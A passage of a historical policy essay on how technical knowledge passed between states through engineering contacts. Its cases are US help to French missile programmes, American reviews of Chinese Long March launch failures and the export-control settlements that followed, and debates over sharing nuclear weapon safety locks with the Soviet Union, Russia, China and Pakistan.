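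Their historical evidence includes the first Soviet bomb. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave Moscow a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviet Union did not test its copy until 1949. The delay is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Soviet programme also had to build the reactors and factories to make plutonium, which took much of that time.

The designers' testimony has a weakness too, because they had an interest in saying that nobody could replace their judgement, especially when governments were debating whether to end nuclear testing. *Nuclear Weapons Experts* (Spinardi, 1998) acknowledges that disagreements about the importance of such knowledge tend to follow social interests. Collins's laser study is more convincing on this point, because the laboratories were trying to make the same device and many failed.

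If these studies are right, a leaked manual poses less risk to a donor than secrecy rules imply, at least when the reader is a beginner. An experienced reader can fill in more of the gaps. By 1973, French engineers had already built missiles and warheads, so the same American document would have helped them far more than it would have helped a country starting from nothing.

### What rules for conversation miss

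Engineers can convey some of what documents leave out by talking to each other. At the August 1973 meeting, Foster reviewed the help the Americans had already given with French missiles. They had helped with bonding solid propellant to the missile's case, correcting gyroscopes that drifted and stopping corrosion in high-pressure nitrogen tanks.

Suppose a French engineer says that the propellant in some motors is coming loose from the case, and an American asks how damp the workshop was when those motors were made. The question contains no classified fact. But if damp air turns out to be the cause, the French will control the workshop's humidity for every motor they build from then on, including those for their next-generation missile.

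The Pentagon's 1973 plan provided for an Air Force colonel to attend every exchange meeting as a monitor and keep the information within authorised limits. The monitor could notice an American quoting a figure classified above Confidential, the usual limit at the time, but he would struggle to recognise an innocent question that saved the French a year of work. He would also need to notice what advisers avoided discussing, because an adviser who freely criticised seven designs but declined to discuss the eighth would reveal something about it.

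Classification levels also don't reflect the value of selection. Foster told Galley that 100,000 Americans worked in the areas the French would ask about, so the difficulty was finding what the French really needed in fifteen years of information. Ullman reported that much of the technology the two countries discussed was unclassified. An expert who picks out the one useful report from thousands of public ones can save a recipient a lot of work without revealing a secret.

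The monitor's duties covered the meetings, but visiting engineers also ate together. According to the Wilson Center, Ullman's sources doubted that anyone could say what the American experts, once permitted to talk, told their French counterparts at meals. Because an American who knew the answer to the French question about the trigger could have given it in a sentence, the White House's refusals in 1975 don't show whether the French got it. The sources' doubts don't prove that anyone revealed a warhead secret.

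### Method and result

A donor can give a recipient a result, which answers one question, or a method, which helps the recipient answer later questions itself. The proposed test of French re-entry materials in Nevada would have produced mainly a result, a yes or no on each material. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt noted that the Pentagon had told the French it would not return the samples, so French engineers could not have studied the damage to learn why a material had survived.

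An adviser who picks one of the recipient's own designs without giving reasons also shares only a result. The choice is easy to pass on and to disguise. Blancard explained that when a French technician presented three possible ways to do something, a trusted official could say which one he wanted. Sonnenfeldt thought the source of advice on missiles would be much harder to hide, presumably because engineers who have to change how they build something need instructions and will ask where those came from.

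An engineer who gives reasons for a judgement passes on a method as well as a result. Kissinger's examples of what an American might say in his seminar were "That's wrong" and "that's complicated". The first rejects one design, while the second gives the French a standard they can apply to others. The 1973 plan also had Americans critique the assumptions and methods that the French used to analyse their missile force, which would have taught the French how to do the analysis better.

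Results can also add up to something close to a method. Suppose a designer knows that the minimum shield thickness needed to survive a test is between 0 and 64 millimetres. By choosing each sample after hearing whether the last one passed, the designer can find it to within a millimetre in six tests. A donor that means to give only one result therefore has to limit the number of tests and decide who chooses the samples.

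Working side by side on a fault teaches the recipient the most about method, because the recipient sees which explanations the expert considers first and how the expert rules them out. Factory visits and long technical meetings can have much the same effect. Written questions and answers are easier to control, since the donor can edit a reply and keep a copy. But sometimes the recipient needs the reasoning as well as the conclusion. An owner who wants to know why a rocket failed, for example, usually needs both to trust the repair. American and Russian specialists later had a related problem when they discussed warhead safety, because explaining why a device is safe can reveal how the warhead works.

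A donor that fears the recipient's next-generation system should be strictest about sharing methods. But sharing results alone can bring a planned weapon into service much sooner. Galley told Kissinger he hoped American help would let France make the weapons in 1978 and 1979 that it would otherwise make in 1984.

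## Reviews of Chinese rocket failures, 1992 to 2003

Between December 1992 and February 1996, three Chinese Long March rockets carrying American-built satellites failed within a minute of launch. Engineers from the American satellite makers Hughes and Loral helped to find out why. They wanted to prevent further failures, but findings that help fix a rocket may also help fix a missile. Much of the evidence comes from the May 1999 report of the Cox Committee, a US House select committee chaired by Christopher Cox.

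### Why satellite makers and insurers wanted answers

American companies used Chinese rockets because American ones were scarce and expensive. The US government had planned to launch nearly all satellites on the space shuttle, so manufacturers had begun to wind down production of ordinary rockets. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, there weren't enough rockets to meet demand. *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), a critique published at Stanford University, put American launch prices at two to four times Chinese or Russian ones. A satellite and its launch cost about $250 million, and insurance often added $50 million.

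When a satellite is destroyed on someone else's rocket, its maker has to show that the satellite wasn't at fault. The maker's next customer also needs insurance, and insurers want to know that the fault won't recur. According to the Cox Committee, an insurance broker told Loral's lawyers that insurers had paid almost $500 million in claims for Chinese launch failures.

The same findings could matter for missiles because space rockets and long-range missiles both have to steer themselves and survive the climb through the atmosphere. In China, the engineers who designed guidance systems for rockets also worked closely with those who designed them for missiles.

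### Optus B2 and the word "improve"

On 21 December 1992 a Long March 2E exploded 48 seconds after liftoff, destroying Optus B2, a communications satellite that Hughes had built for an Australian company. The rocket was passing through the speed of sound, a point at which airflow shakes a rocket hard. Chinese investigators concluded that the rocket had no flaw that could have caused the failure. By January Al Wittmann, Hughes's chief technologist, was sure that the fairing, the shell that protects a satellite during the climb, had collapsed and crushed Optus B2.

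Hughes had a State Department licence to export the satellite for launch, but it needed separate approval to give any technical assistance that might help China "design, develop, or enhance the performance" of its Long March rockets or missiles.

In April 1993 Donald Majors, of Hughes's Washington office, reported on an informal inquiry to the State Department about whether the company could discuss the fairing. He said Hughes had a good chance of getting a licence if it could prove that the data had no use except to make the satellite safer on a new launch, but the department would almost certainly refuse if there was even a slight possibility that the data could affect Chinese missiles. Hardly any useful advice about a rocket's structure could meet that standard. A slide for Hughes's executives said the company was unlikely to get the licence, and Hughes apparently never applied.

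Hughes passed on its advice anyway. In June it prepared charts suggesting that China strengthen the fairing's seam and stop the two halves from overlapping. A fax sheet approving the transfer carries the signature of a Pentagon monitor, Lieutenant Colonel Allen Coates. He later doubted that he had approved it and said he had no authority to do so.

The Cox Committee's investigators asked Donald Leedle, who coordinated Hughes's export controls, whether these changes would improve the fairing. Leedle said that "'improve' is a difficult word" but conceded that they might prevent a failure. A fairing mainly has to hold together until it is time to open, so preventing a failure is nearly the same as improving it. The licence was written as if officials could ban enhanced rocket performance and still let Hughes make its satellites safe to launch, but the satellites would be safe only if the rocket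 performed better.

The two sides also bargained over blame, and in May 1993 they signed minutes accepting that no flaw in the rocket or the satellite had caused the loss. John Perkins, a Hughes negotiator, said the agreement amounted to a promise not to blame the fairing publicly, followed by "Now, go fix the fairing." China added fasteners but not the structural reinforcement that Hughes wanted, apparently because that would have meant admitting fault. Steven Burke, a Hughes engineer, called the proposed changes "token". The replacement satellite, Optus B3, nevertheless reached orbit in August 1994.

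### Apstar 2 and the wrong department

On 26 January 1995 another Long March 2E exploded about 50 seconds after liftoff, carrying Apstar 2, which Hughes had built for a Hong Kong company. Hughes had added instruments to the satellite after the previous loss, and their data helped it again identify the fairing as the cause. It concluded that strong winter winds had torn the fairing open as the rocket passed through the speed of sound. Chinese engineers blamed vibration where the satellite joined the rocket. The Hong Kong newspaper Ta Kung Pao suggested the explosion might have been deliberate, according to the South China Morning Post's *report hints satellite sabotage*.

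Hughes engineers examined China's "coupled loads analysis", a calculation of how the rocket and the satellite shake each other in flight. A modest vibration can become destructive if it matches a frequency at which the satellite naturally vibrates. The engineers found the analysis deficient and spent extended periods in Beijing working on it with their Chinese counterparts.

By then the Commerce Department licensed this kind of satellite, but the State Department still controlled any information that could improve a rocket. Hughes and Commerce officials agreed on this division in March 1995. But the next month Gene Christiansen, a Commerce licensing officer, cleared charts on the fairing's weaknesses for release to China. In August he cleared Hughes's final reports on the grounds that they contained no design data.

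Christiansen said he had assumed that the fairing was part of the satellite, and he later acknowledged that the approval was a mistake. Commerce, NASA and three other departments and agencies all told the Cox Committee that the fairing was part of the rocket. His other reason was no better, because a designer can use a list of a part's weaknesses to decide where to start, even though the list isn't a design.

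China then strengthened the fairing, improved its loads analysis and set stricter wind limits for launches. Of these changes, the wind limits were the closest to pure safety assistance. A commercial rocket can wait for a calm day, but a country under attack may not be able to delay its missiles. A rule against launching in high winds therefore adds little to a missile force, whereas a stronger fairing helps in any weather.

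### The Intelsat 708 review

On 15 February 1996 a Long March 3B rocket carrying Intelsat 708, a satellite built by Loral, tipped over before clearing the launch tower. It flew roughly parallel to the ground, hit a hillside after 22 seconds and destroyed a nearby village. Chinese officials reported six deaths, while others estimated about 100.

Within two weeks, Chinese investigators had traced the crash to the inertial measurement unit, which tracks the rocket's orientation. They believed a wire in the unit's inner frame had repeatedly disconnected and reconnected. Insurers of another satellite due to fly on a Long March said they would cover it only after a final report and an independent review. China Great Wall Industry Corporation, the state launch company, asked Wah Lim, a Loral vice president, to lead the review. Lim recruited engineers from Loral, Hughes and Daimler-Benz, as well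 as several retired experts. They met Chinese engineers in California and Beijing that April and May.

The reviewers doubted the Chinese explanation because it reproduced only the first seven or eight seconds of the flight. They also questioned why the Chinese had dismissed as bad data a flat reading from the follow-up frame, another part of the unit. They named two other possible locations for the fault and recommended testing all three. Ten days after receiving the final report, Chinese engineers began testing the follow-up frame. They found the fault there, in the wiring of an amplifier, and discarded their original explanation.

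In March, Chinese engineers had listed a fault in the follow-up frame among four possible causes, then ruled it out. The reviewers got them to reconsider it. This can help a great deal, because a team that has wrongly ruled out the right cause won't find it by testing the others.

Loral had no licence for any of this work. It told the reviewers so in a briefing, but said they could still ask questions and "indicate acceptance or rejection of conclusions", which is close to the negative guidance that Kissinger had offered France. It also said they could discuss anything in the public domain. State Department officials disagreed, saying that an experienced engineer who gives a foreigner an encyclopaedia article during a technical discussion may be providing a "defence service" that needs a licence. Unlike classification rules, this standard covers an expert's selection of useful public facts.

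Loral had other warnings. Stephen Bryen, an outside member of its security committee, had recommended on 11 April that the State Department see any report before China did, but nobody told Lim. Two licences Loral received in early 1996 for other launches specifically excluded discussion of rocket failures. Nick Yen, the review's secretary, faxed a draft to Beijing on 7 May and the final version, without its attachments, on 10 May. Loral's export control manager said he had told Yen earlier that day not to send it without government approval.

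The review began partly out of concern for safety. Loral's president, Robert Berry, said he had let Lim take the job because of serious safety problems at the launch site. In the final report, the reviewers expressed great concern about these problems but made no general recommendations, leaving China to work out a plan with each customer. Advice on clearing villages before a launch could have saved lives without revealing anything about guidance. The reviewers spent far more effort on the guidance unit, which the insurers had asked about.

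A Pentagon export analyst, Robert Kovac, read about the review in the trade newspaper Space News and phoned Loral. The State Department then told Loral and Hughes, which had supplied two of the reviewers, to stop and to disclose what they had shared. In its disclosure, Loral said that not seeking approval was a serious mistake, but it didn't admit breaking the rules and said the harm appeared to be minimal. Hughes said its employees had made no unauthorised export.

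### Whether the rockets became more reliable

The Long March 2E flew too rarely to show whether the 1995 repairs made it more reliable. Two of its first five flights failed. After the repairs it flew twice more, in November and December 1995, and both flights succeeded. The Defense Department took this as a sign that the changes had worked, but if the rocket's reliability had still been 60%, it would have had a 36% chance of two successes in a row. The new wind limits also make it hard to tell how much the stronger fairing contributed.

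The evidence for Long March rockets as a whole is better. The Congressional Research Service (2003) recorded 28 consecutive successful Chinese launches after the failures. Rockets that were 90% reliable would have about a 5% chance of such a run, and rockets that were 80% reliable about a 0.2% chance. China's rockets were therefore probably more than 90% reliable by then.

It is harder to say how much of this was due to the Americans. In April 1997 Chinese officials announced 44 corrective actions for the Long March 3B, which together addressed all the reviewers' recommendations. The Cox Committee pointed out that only two of the 44 expressly matched items on a Chinese list from before the review. Loral replied that none of the improvements resulted from its participation. Lewis Franklin, a retired intelligence expert who wrote the missile chapter of the Stanford critique, thought the actions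 mainly involved closer attention to design reviews, testing and quality control, which anyone would expect after a string of failures.

A Chinese rebuttal republished by the Federation of American Scientists (1999) denied that the Long March 2E's fairing had been at fault. It said other Long March rockets still used the same type of fairing without reinforcement and that all their later launches had succeeded. This evidence isn't decisive, because similar fairings can face different forces on different rockets.

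The evidence of American influence is strongest for the follow-up frame, because Chinese engineers changed course so soon after they received the report. A US interagency team concluded in 1998 that the review might have helped China find the cause sooner. Finding it sooner could have prevented further failures, since two other Long March models used the same guidance system. Franklin criticized much of the Cox report but tended to agree that the review might have sped up the discovery.

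### Whether the missiles did

The argument that Chinese missiles became more reliable is based on shared engineers and similar parts, not on missile tests. A vice-director of the Beijing institute that designed control devices attended both rounds of the Intelsat review. The Cox Committee thought he had probably ensured that anything significant reached the missile programme.

American agencies disagreed about the Intelsat review, partly because they had assessed different things. In June 1996 the CIA found that the reviewers' report had disclosed no significant missile technology, but the agency had considered only that document and only the risk of missile proliferation. In 1997 the Pentagon's technology security office considered the wider exchange and concluded that it would probably improve the reliability of Chinese ballistic missiles, especially their guidance systems.

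The Cox Committee judged that China could adapt the Long March 3B's guidance unit for the DF-31, a road-mobile missile then in development, if it made the unit more rugged. The interagency team thought the unit was an unlikely choice for future long-range missiles. Franklin called the committee's judgment "overly speculative" because a mobile missile has to endure rough roads and faster acceleration.

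The link is even weaker for the fairing, because China's deployed missiles didn't have one. The Cox Committee's chapter on Hughes was inconsistent about future missiles. Its summary said China's next mobile long-range missiles would probably not use fairings, but a later passage said the next generation of long-range or submarine missiles probably would.

The committee rejected some of the more alarming claims. According to the Arms Control Association's *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective*, it found that Chinese rockets and missiles might have gained reliability but not range, payload or accuracy. Even a small gain in reliability could have mattered, however. Johnston and colleagues estimated that China had about twenty missiles able to reach the United States, so making them a tenth more reliable would have had the same effect as adding two.

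The military benefit is easier to trace through satellites than through missiles. China also launched military satellites on Long March rockets, so a more reliable rocket would help its armed forces even if the repair were never applied to a missile. Franklin answered that reliable Chinese rockets were also in America's interest, because their commercial launches mostly carried American-built satellites.

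### Whether Chinese engineers learned to diagnose faults

The interagency team worried most about what Chinese engineers had learned from watching Western experts diagnose a failure. Those engineers could later use the same methods on missiles.

The Hughes case provides the most detailed evidence. In December 1998 the State Department concluded that the Apstar 2 investigation had served as a "tutorial", in which Hughes pointed out errors in how Chinese engineers examined debris, interpreted flight data and calculated loads. The department also judged that Hughes had given more detailed help after Apstar 2 than the reviewers gave after Intelsat 708. A CIA analyst who had visited Hughes in July 1995 recalled an engineer describing a "free-flow exchange" that covered both what Hughes had done and what the Chinese should do. The State Department reviewed only written exchanges, so it may have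 missed some of the tacit knowledge the engineers shared.

The Chinese rebuttal denied that China had acquired the modelling technique through the investigation. Johnston and colleagues also doubted much of the committee's case, but they accepted that the example of "rigorous, objective fault analysis" might help China with future missiles. Franklin was more sceptical in his own chapter, suggesting that junior Chinese engineers were probably already doing similar analysis. He thought the Americans' main lesson was never to accept an explanation that conflicts with any of the flight data.

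In 1993 Chinese officials wouldn't admit that the fairing had failed, but in 1996 Chinese engineers abandoned their own explanation of the Intelsat crash when tests contradicted it. The insurers may deserve as much credit for this change as the Americans, since they had made it costly to defend a weak explanation. Better failure diagnosis is still the most plausible of the possible gains for China's missile programme, because even the critics largely accepted that it could have occurred, though nobody measured how much Chinese engineers improved.

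### The settlements

Loral settled with the government in 2002. It agreed to pay a $14 million fine and spend $6 million on complying with export rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing, Hughes to Pay $32 Million for Helping China With Technology*. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business in 2000, disputed the allegations for longer. In December 2002 the State Department sent them a letter listing 123 alleged violations and put the case before an administrative judge.

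Boeing stressed that it had not owned the business at the time. According to *Statement from Randy Brinkley, President of Boeing Satellite Systems*, Hughes had kept responsibility for any fines. On 4 March 2003 the department signed an agreement with both companies for a civil penalty of $32 million, as SpaceNews reported. This included $12 million for compliance measures. Each company also had to appoint an outside officer to oversee its exports, according to Via Satellite's *Export Missteps Spur Reforms* (2003).

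Both cases ended in civil settlements, so the payments don't prove that missiles benefited or even that every charge was sound. Some of the charges against Hughes and Boeing concerned data on two other satellites rather than failure reviews, according to SpaceRef's *State Department Daily Press Briefing 2 Jan 2003* (2003). The penalties were substantial but smaller than the price of a satellite such as Apstar 2, which was valued at $93 million on its export licence.

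### A separate licence for failure reviews

Congress changed the law before the Cox Committee had finished its work. A defence act passed in 1998 returned satellite licensing to the State Department from 15 March 1999. It also required a company to get a licence before taking part in a launch failure investigation, even if it already had a licence for the launch. Government monitors had to attend the investigation at the company's expense.

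Johnston and colleagues thought it had been unclear whether the old rules required a separate licence for failure analysis. Their argument is stronger for Apstar 2, where Hughes had a Commerce official's approval, than for Intelsat 708, because Loral had been told in writing, for two other launches, that its licences did not cover such work. The new law made the requirement explicit.

A separate licence makes sense because a failure changes what the two sides need to discuss. Before a launch, a satellite maker can mostly discuss only the satellite's size, weight and connections. After a crash, both sides want to know what failed, and either may suspect the other's hardware. But applying for a licence takes time, and engineers investigating a failure usually face pressure to finish before the next launch. Loral's technology control manager said there was no time to get a licence before the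 Chinese engineers arrived.

The critics objected more to the other new rules. Congress had exempted launches in NATO countries and by other major allies, but the State Department applied the exemption only to monitoring and required licences for exports to allies too. Franklin predicted that the number of licences would rise from a few dozen a year to perhaps thousands, and that European manufacturers would take business from American ones. The rules also covered university research satellites. Stanford withdrew from an international project because it would have had to register as a munitions contractor. The University of California, Berkeley, decided to register.

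Franklin wrote only months after the rules took effect, so his figures for licences and lost sales were forecasts. If he was right, little of the cost would have come from licensing failure reviews, because there had been only three such failures in 38 months. The wider rules affected every American satellite sold for launch abroad, including those to be launched on French rockets.

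## Sharing nuclear weapon safety devices with rivals and uncertain allies

A coded lock adds nothing to a warhead's yield or range, so a state that fears an accident in another country's arsenal has a reason to share its locks. The United States has rarely done so. It told the Soviet Union about the concept but refused to help China or Pakistan develop locks. It worked with Russia for more than a decade on protecting warheads, apparently without supplying any locks.

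Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compared these four cases in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), using archives and 20 interviews. He argues that a donor can share a general idea or a simple device without much contact between experts, but can share a complex device only if its engineers already have working relations with the recipient's. Complex devices require tacit knowledge, which engineers are unlikely to share with people they have just met.

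### Why a fence is easier to give than a lock

A donor can help fence a warhead depot without learning how the weapons inside work, but designing a container for a warhead's plutonium core requires some information about the core. In 1992, American and Russian engineers began designing one to protect cores from crashes and fires during transport and storage. In *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (Hecker, 2023), the American engineer Jerry Freedman recalled that the size and heat output of the Russian cores were sensitive subjects. The core has to fit in the container, and plutonium gives off heat roughly in proportion to its mass, so a designer who knows the heat output can estimate the amount of plutonium. A recipient can hide the true size and heat output by giving maximums well above them.

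A lock has to go inside the weapon, and engineers have to find every way of arming the weapon without going through the lock, such as wiring around it. To do this, they need to know how the arming circuit runs and what signals it carries.

Some of a lock's protection doesn't depend on the weapon's design. If a code has six digits and the lock disables itself after ten wrong guesses, a thief has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing it. An official can explain that principle in a speech, and the recipient can apply it to any weapon. But designing protection against rewiring requires the recipient's circuit diagrams. The donor also has to explain which attacks its lock resists and how, and that information would help anyone trying to defeat the locks on the donor's own weapons.

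### An idea for the Soviet Union

In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe. That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described them in a public speech in Michigan. According to Ding, Soviet officials learned of the idea through speeches and meetings in 1962 and 1963. The Americans supplied no hardware, and Soviet engineers could design locks to suit their own weapons.

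It is hard to know how much difference this made. Coded locks were an old idea, and Soviet leaders had their own reasons to keep warheads from disobedient officers. The speeches may have mattered more as evidence that the Americans trusted locks on their own weapons. That evidence might do more than a drawing to persuade a general who worries that a lock will jam in wartime.

### Russia and the warhead exchange

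After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Russia had to move and dismantle large numbers of warheads during an economic crisis. Its weapon designers also remembered the 1986 Chernobyl accident. Rady Ilkaev, of the Russian weapons institute VNIIEF, told Hecker's roundtable that most of them had concluded that safety required technical solutions as well as good organisation. He said the Americans were ahead in technical solutions.

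Engineers from the two countries had already worked together in 1988, when they measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The Soviet side worried that the measuring cables would also pick up electromagnetic signals containing secrets, but it struggled to explain the problem without revealing secrets. The engineers solved it by filtering out the high-frequency part of the signal, which wasn't needed for measuring the explosion's yield. Few attempts to separate permitted from forbidden information have worked so well, and this one did because the engineers knew exactly which part of the signal they needed.

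Evgeny Avrorin, of a second Russian weapons institute, VNIITF, said the trust built in those tests shaped all the later cooperation. In July 1993 scientists from the American weapons laboratories met their Russian counterparts in Yekaterinburg, although their governments had no formal agreement on warhead safety. By the end of September they had 40 joint projects under way, worth a total of $500,000, and the Americans had dealt with several hundred Russian specialists.

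The United States and Russia signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement in December 1994, and it took effect the following June. Rodion Voznyuk of VNIITF said earlier workshops had shown Russian security officials that scientists could talk without breaking the rules. Participants like Voznyuk are good witnesses to how the cooperation worked, though they naturally give a lot of credit to their own friendships.

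The exchange made faster progress on subjects that revealed less about the warhead. German Smirnov, who helped lead a working group on storage and transport, recalled that his group could advance more easily because it dealt with the least sensitive issues. The group delivered railway cars, tools and emergency equipment to Russia. When the designer Arkady Brish went to lecture in the United States, his minister told him he could explain broad approaches but not details.

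Ding's main example of complex sharing is TOBOS, a system for monitoring the containers that hold Russian warheads. Sandia, the American laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of warheads, issued *Safety and security technologies for Russian warheads (TOBOS) draft* (2004) and a paper by its Russian counterpart, VNIIA, *Russian technologies to provide security and monitoring of NW containers during transportation* (2005). According to Ding, the cooperation lasted until 2007, and the Americans helped without sharing their own code. A monitoring system can work largely from outside the warhead, for example by detecting that someone has opened the container. If Russian engineers write the code themselves, they have less reason to fear that it contains something hidden.

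The cooperation probably produced some capability uplift. Lev Ryabev, a former deputy minister of atomic energy, said joint work on computing and physics gave Russia no practical solutions for its warheads. But he added that it deepened Russian understanding of the underlying science and had a "positive impact" on the scientists who maintained the weapons. If engineers need to work together before they can share complex safety devices, the donor may have to accept some uplift from that earlier work.

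The Americans refused some requests that would have added more to Russia's capabilities. Russian officials left a meeting with the US energy secretary believing that Russia would receive modern high-speed computers. The State and Commerce departments prohibited the transfer, which caused resentment for years.

### China's requests

Chinese specialists had asked for locks at least a decade before the request that Ding dates to the 1990s. Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997, describes a 1982 visit to China's Lop Nur test site by Harold Agnew, one of his predecessors. Agnew went as a private citizen and brought back a Chinese request for help with PALs. Energy Department officials turned it down, saying the Non-Proliferation Treaty didn't allow such help. Agnew thought this was very short-sighted.

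The treaty was a weak reason to refuse. China first tested a nuclear weapon in 1964, so the treaty's ban on assistance didn't apply to it, just as it didn't apply to France. The Atomic Energy Act was probably a more serious obstacle. The visit still benefited the United States, because Agnew took home rock samples that Los Alamos could use to study how explosions at Lop Nur shook the ground.

By 1994 Los Alamos scientists had concluded that China designed its warheads mainly for reliability and depended on careful handling for safety. The warheads apparently weren't "one-point safe", meaning that if the high explosive accidentally went off at a single point, it might cause a significant nuclear explosion. A lock can't prevent this kind of accident, so the owner has to change the warhead's design and may want to test the new one.

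When Hecker visited China's weapons laboratory that October, his hosts said they needed a few more nuclear tests to improve safety. China conducted one the same week without telling him. Hecker cites a 2025 history by the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang, who found that the test demonstrated principles for a new generation of warheads, which later let China put several on one missile. The safety explanation was partly true, because in July 1996 China tested a device with insensitive high explosive. But the last Chinese tests made warheads lighter and smaller as well as safer, so an American adviser could hardly have helped with the safety work alone.

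Hecker recommended that a new exchange programme with China include weapon safety. The State Department limited it to non-proliferation and safeguards, and officials from several agencies supervised the scientists closely. Many in Washington worried about Chinese espionage and Chinese links to weapons programmes in Pakistan and North Korea. Joint projects began in 1997, and in June 1998 the two sides spent a week in Beijing demonstrating equipment for guarding and accounting for nuclear material. Hecker and his colleagues hoped work like this would build enough trust to move on to weapon safety.

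The Cox Committee's 1999 report ended those hopes. It criticised the rocket reviews and concluded that China had stolen American warhead designs, and contact between the two countries' weapons laboratories stopped. China later said it would resume contact only if a senior American official stated in writing that the past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. The Bush administration was willing to call it legal but not beneficial.

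Simpler security help continued through China's civilian agencies. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American laboratories helped improve physical protection at 11 facilities holding radioactive material.

### Pakistan's red lines

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States began a secret programme to help Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons. The programme had cost almost $100 million by 2007, according to Physics Today's *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (2007), which summarises a New York Times investigation. Some of the money paid for training Pakistani staff in the United States and, the NZ Herald reported, for a training centre in Pakistan that was still far from operational.

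Arms Control Wonk's *No PALs For Paks* (2007) noted that the Bush administration also considered sharing PALs with Pakistan but decided that it couldn't. The New York Times attributed the decision to legal restrictions. The legal objection was stronger for Pakistan than for China, because Pakistan first tested in 1998, too late to count as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. The Times also reported that Pakistanis feared a hidden "kill switch" in any American device.

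Pakistan was reluctant to reveal important details about its arsenal. Its Foreign Office called the Times's account distorted and said the country's "red lines" on such cooperation had always been clear, according to Dawn's *N-weapons security report distorted* (2007). Even if Congress had changed the law, American engineers would have struggled to fit an advanced lock to a weapon Pakistan wouldn't describe. The secrecy also made the simpler help hard to assess, and a former official told the Times that "you are never sure what you really accomplished."

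### How well Ding's theory fits

All four cases fit Ding's theory, but each also has another plausible explanation.

| Recipient | Relations between engineers | What the United States shared | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1962–63 | Few | The idea of a lock | An idea revealed little about American weapons |
| China, 1982–99 | Friendly but limited | Help with guarding and accounting for nuclear material | Fear of espionage, and American law |
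| Pakistan, after 2001 | Few | Training and basic security | The Non-Proliferation Treaty, and fear of a kill switch |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Extensive | Transport safety and help with container monitoring | Russia had less to learn |

The contrast between Russia and China is the most important evidence for the theory, but the two countries also differed in how much uplift the same help would have given them. The United States had conducted 1,054 nuclear tests, the Soviet Union 715 and China about 45. Hecker says American scientists worked with the Russians as peers, while China would have had more to learn. A donor that cared only about limiting uplift would therefore have been more open with Russia, even if its engineers had known both countries equally well.

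The cases also involve different devices. China and Pakistan wanted or discussed locks that go inside a weapon, whereas TOBOS monitored containers. None of the four cases includes an American lock in a rival's warhead, so they can't show that good relations would have been enough to share one. The French safety talks suggest that good relations might not be enough, since American and French engineers met repeatedly but the law still kept the details of PALs out of the discussion. This doesn't contradict Ding, who argues only that working relations are necessary.

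American officials refused China's request for locks in the 1980s and excluded weapon safety from the exchange programme in 1994, five years before the Cox report, so the report doesn't explain why China failed to get them. The report may explain why relations between the engineers never became closer. But the Russians and Americans took only about two and a half years to go from their first work on containers to a signed agreement on warhead safety. The Chinese programme ran for about four years without covering warhead safety, mainly because Washington had excluded it.

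Governments therefore had a lot of control over the relations that Ding uses to explain what they shared. In Russia, those relations also influenced government decisions, because the workshops gave officials the confidence to sign an agreement. Ding is probably right that a state can't share an advanced lock with a rival whose engineers are strangers. But his four cases don't show that closer contact would have changed US decisions about China or Pakistan.

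In 1994, Los Alamos scientists thought that Russia might already have helped China with PALs. Chinese and Russian weapons institutes had resumed contact only around 1992, so such help would suggest that two years of renewed relations can be enough for this kind of sharing. However, Hecker gives no direct evidence that it happened. If it did, the American refusal didn't keep PALs from China and only deprived the United States of a chance to learn about Chinese weapons.

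### Whether locks encourage riskier postures

Even if a donor can share a lock, the recipient may respond by taking more risks. A state without locks can protect its warheads by storing them in parts, so that a thief or a rebellious officer would have to raid more than one place. The political scientist Peter Feaver has argued that a state with better locks may feel safe enough to keep its weapons assembled or on higher alert.

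The economist Sam Peltzman made a similar argument about cars in 1975. Engineering studies implied that American road deaths would have been 20% higher without compulsory safety equipment. Peltzman concluded that drivers had cancelled out almost all of this benefit by driving more dangerously. Some of his data suggested that fewer car occupants died but more pedestrians did. Like the pedestrians, neighbouring states would face more danger if a country put its weapons on higher alert, and they would have no say in the decision.

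Economists have disputed how large this effect is for cars, and it could be larger or smaller for nuclear weapons. A driver can speed up without asking anyone, but a government raising its alert level has to consider the cost and how its enemies will react.

To estimate how much behaviour would have to change to cancel the benefit of locks, suppose an arsenal without locks has a 1% annual chance of unauthorised use if its owner keeps it assembled all year, and a 0.01% chance if the owner stores it in parts. If the weapons are assembled for a fraction f of the year, the annual risk as a percentage is 1 × f + 0.01 × (1 − f). If they are assembled for 5% of the year, or about 18 days, the risk is roughly 0.06%.

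Now suppose locks reduce the risk from assembled weapons tenfold, to 0.1% a year. If the owner doesn't change its habits, the total risk falls to about 0.015%. If it keeps the weapons assembled all year, the total risk rises to 0.1%, which is higher than it was before the locks. The risk is the same as before the locks if the weapons are assembled for about 55% of the year.

The main reply to Feaver is that a state would assemble its weapons in a crisis even without locks. In this example, those 18 days account for 84% of the risk without locks, so most of the benefit of locks comes when the owner would have taken the risk anyway. American history supports this reply, since the United States had already stationed nuclear weapons across Europe when Kennedy ordered locks for them.

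The reply is weaker for a state that is still deciding whether to keep its weapons ready in peacetime, because locks may remove the main internal objection to doing so. Weapons that are already assembled can be fired sooner, which gives an enemy less warning. The locks would then increase the state's capability without changing what the warhead or missile can do.

### When to help a new nuclear state

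In *Managing Nuclear Proliferation*, Feaver and Niou (1996) used formal models to study when the United States should help a new nuclear state make its weapons safer. They start from the premise that when non-proliferation policy denies materials to a state determined to build a bomb, that state becomes more likely to build an unsafe one. The United States can then keep condemning the programme, attack it, or accept the weapons and help with safety.

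They argue that the right choice depends partly on whether the United States is a "purist" or a "pragmatist" about the spread of nuclear weapons. A purist would be slow to give up the goal of disarming the new nuclear state, while a pragmatist would settle sooner for a safer arsenal. The choice also depends on the new state's size, its relations with the United States and its tolerance for risk.

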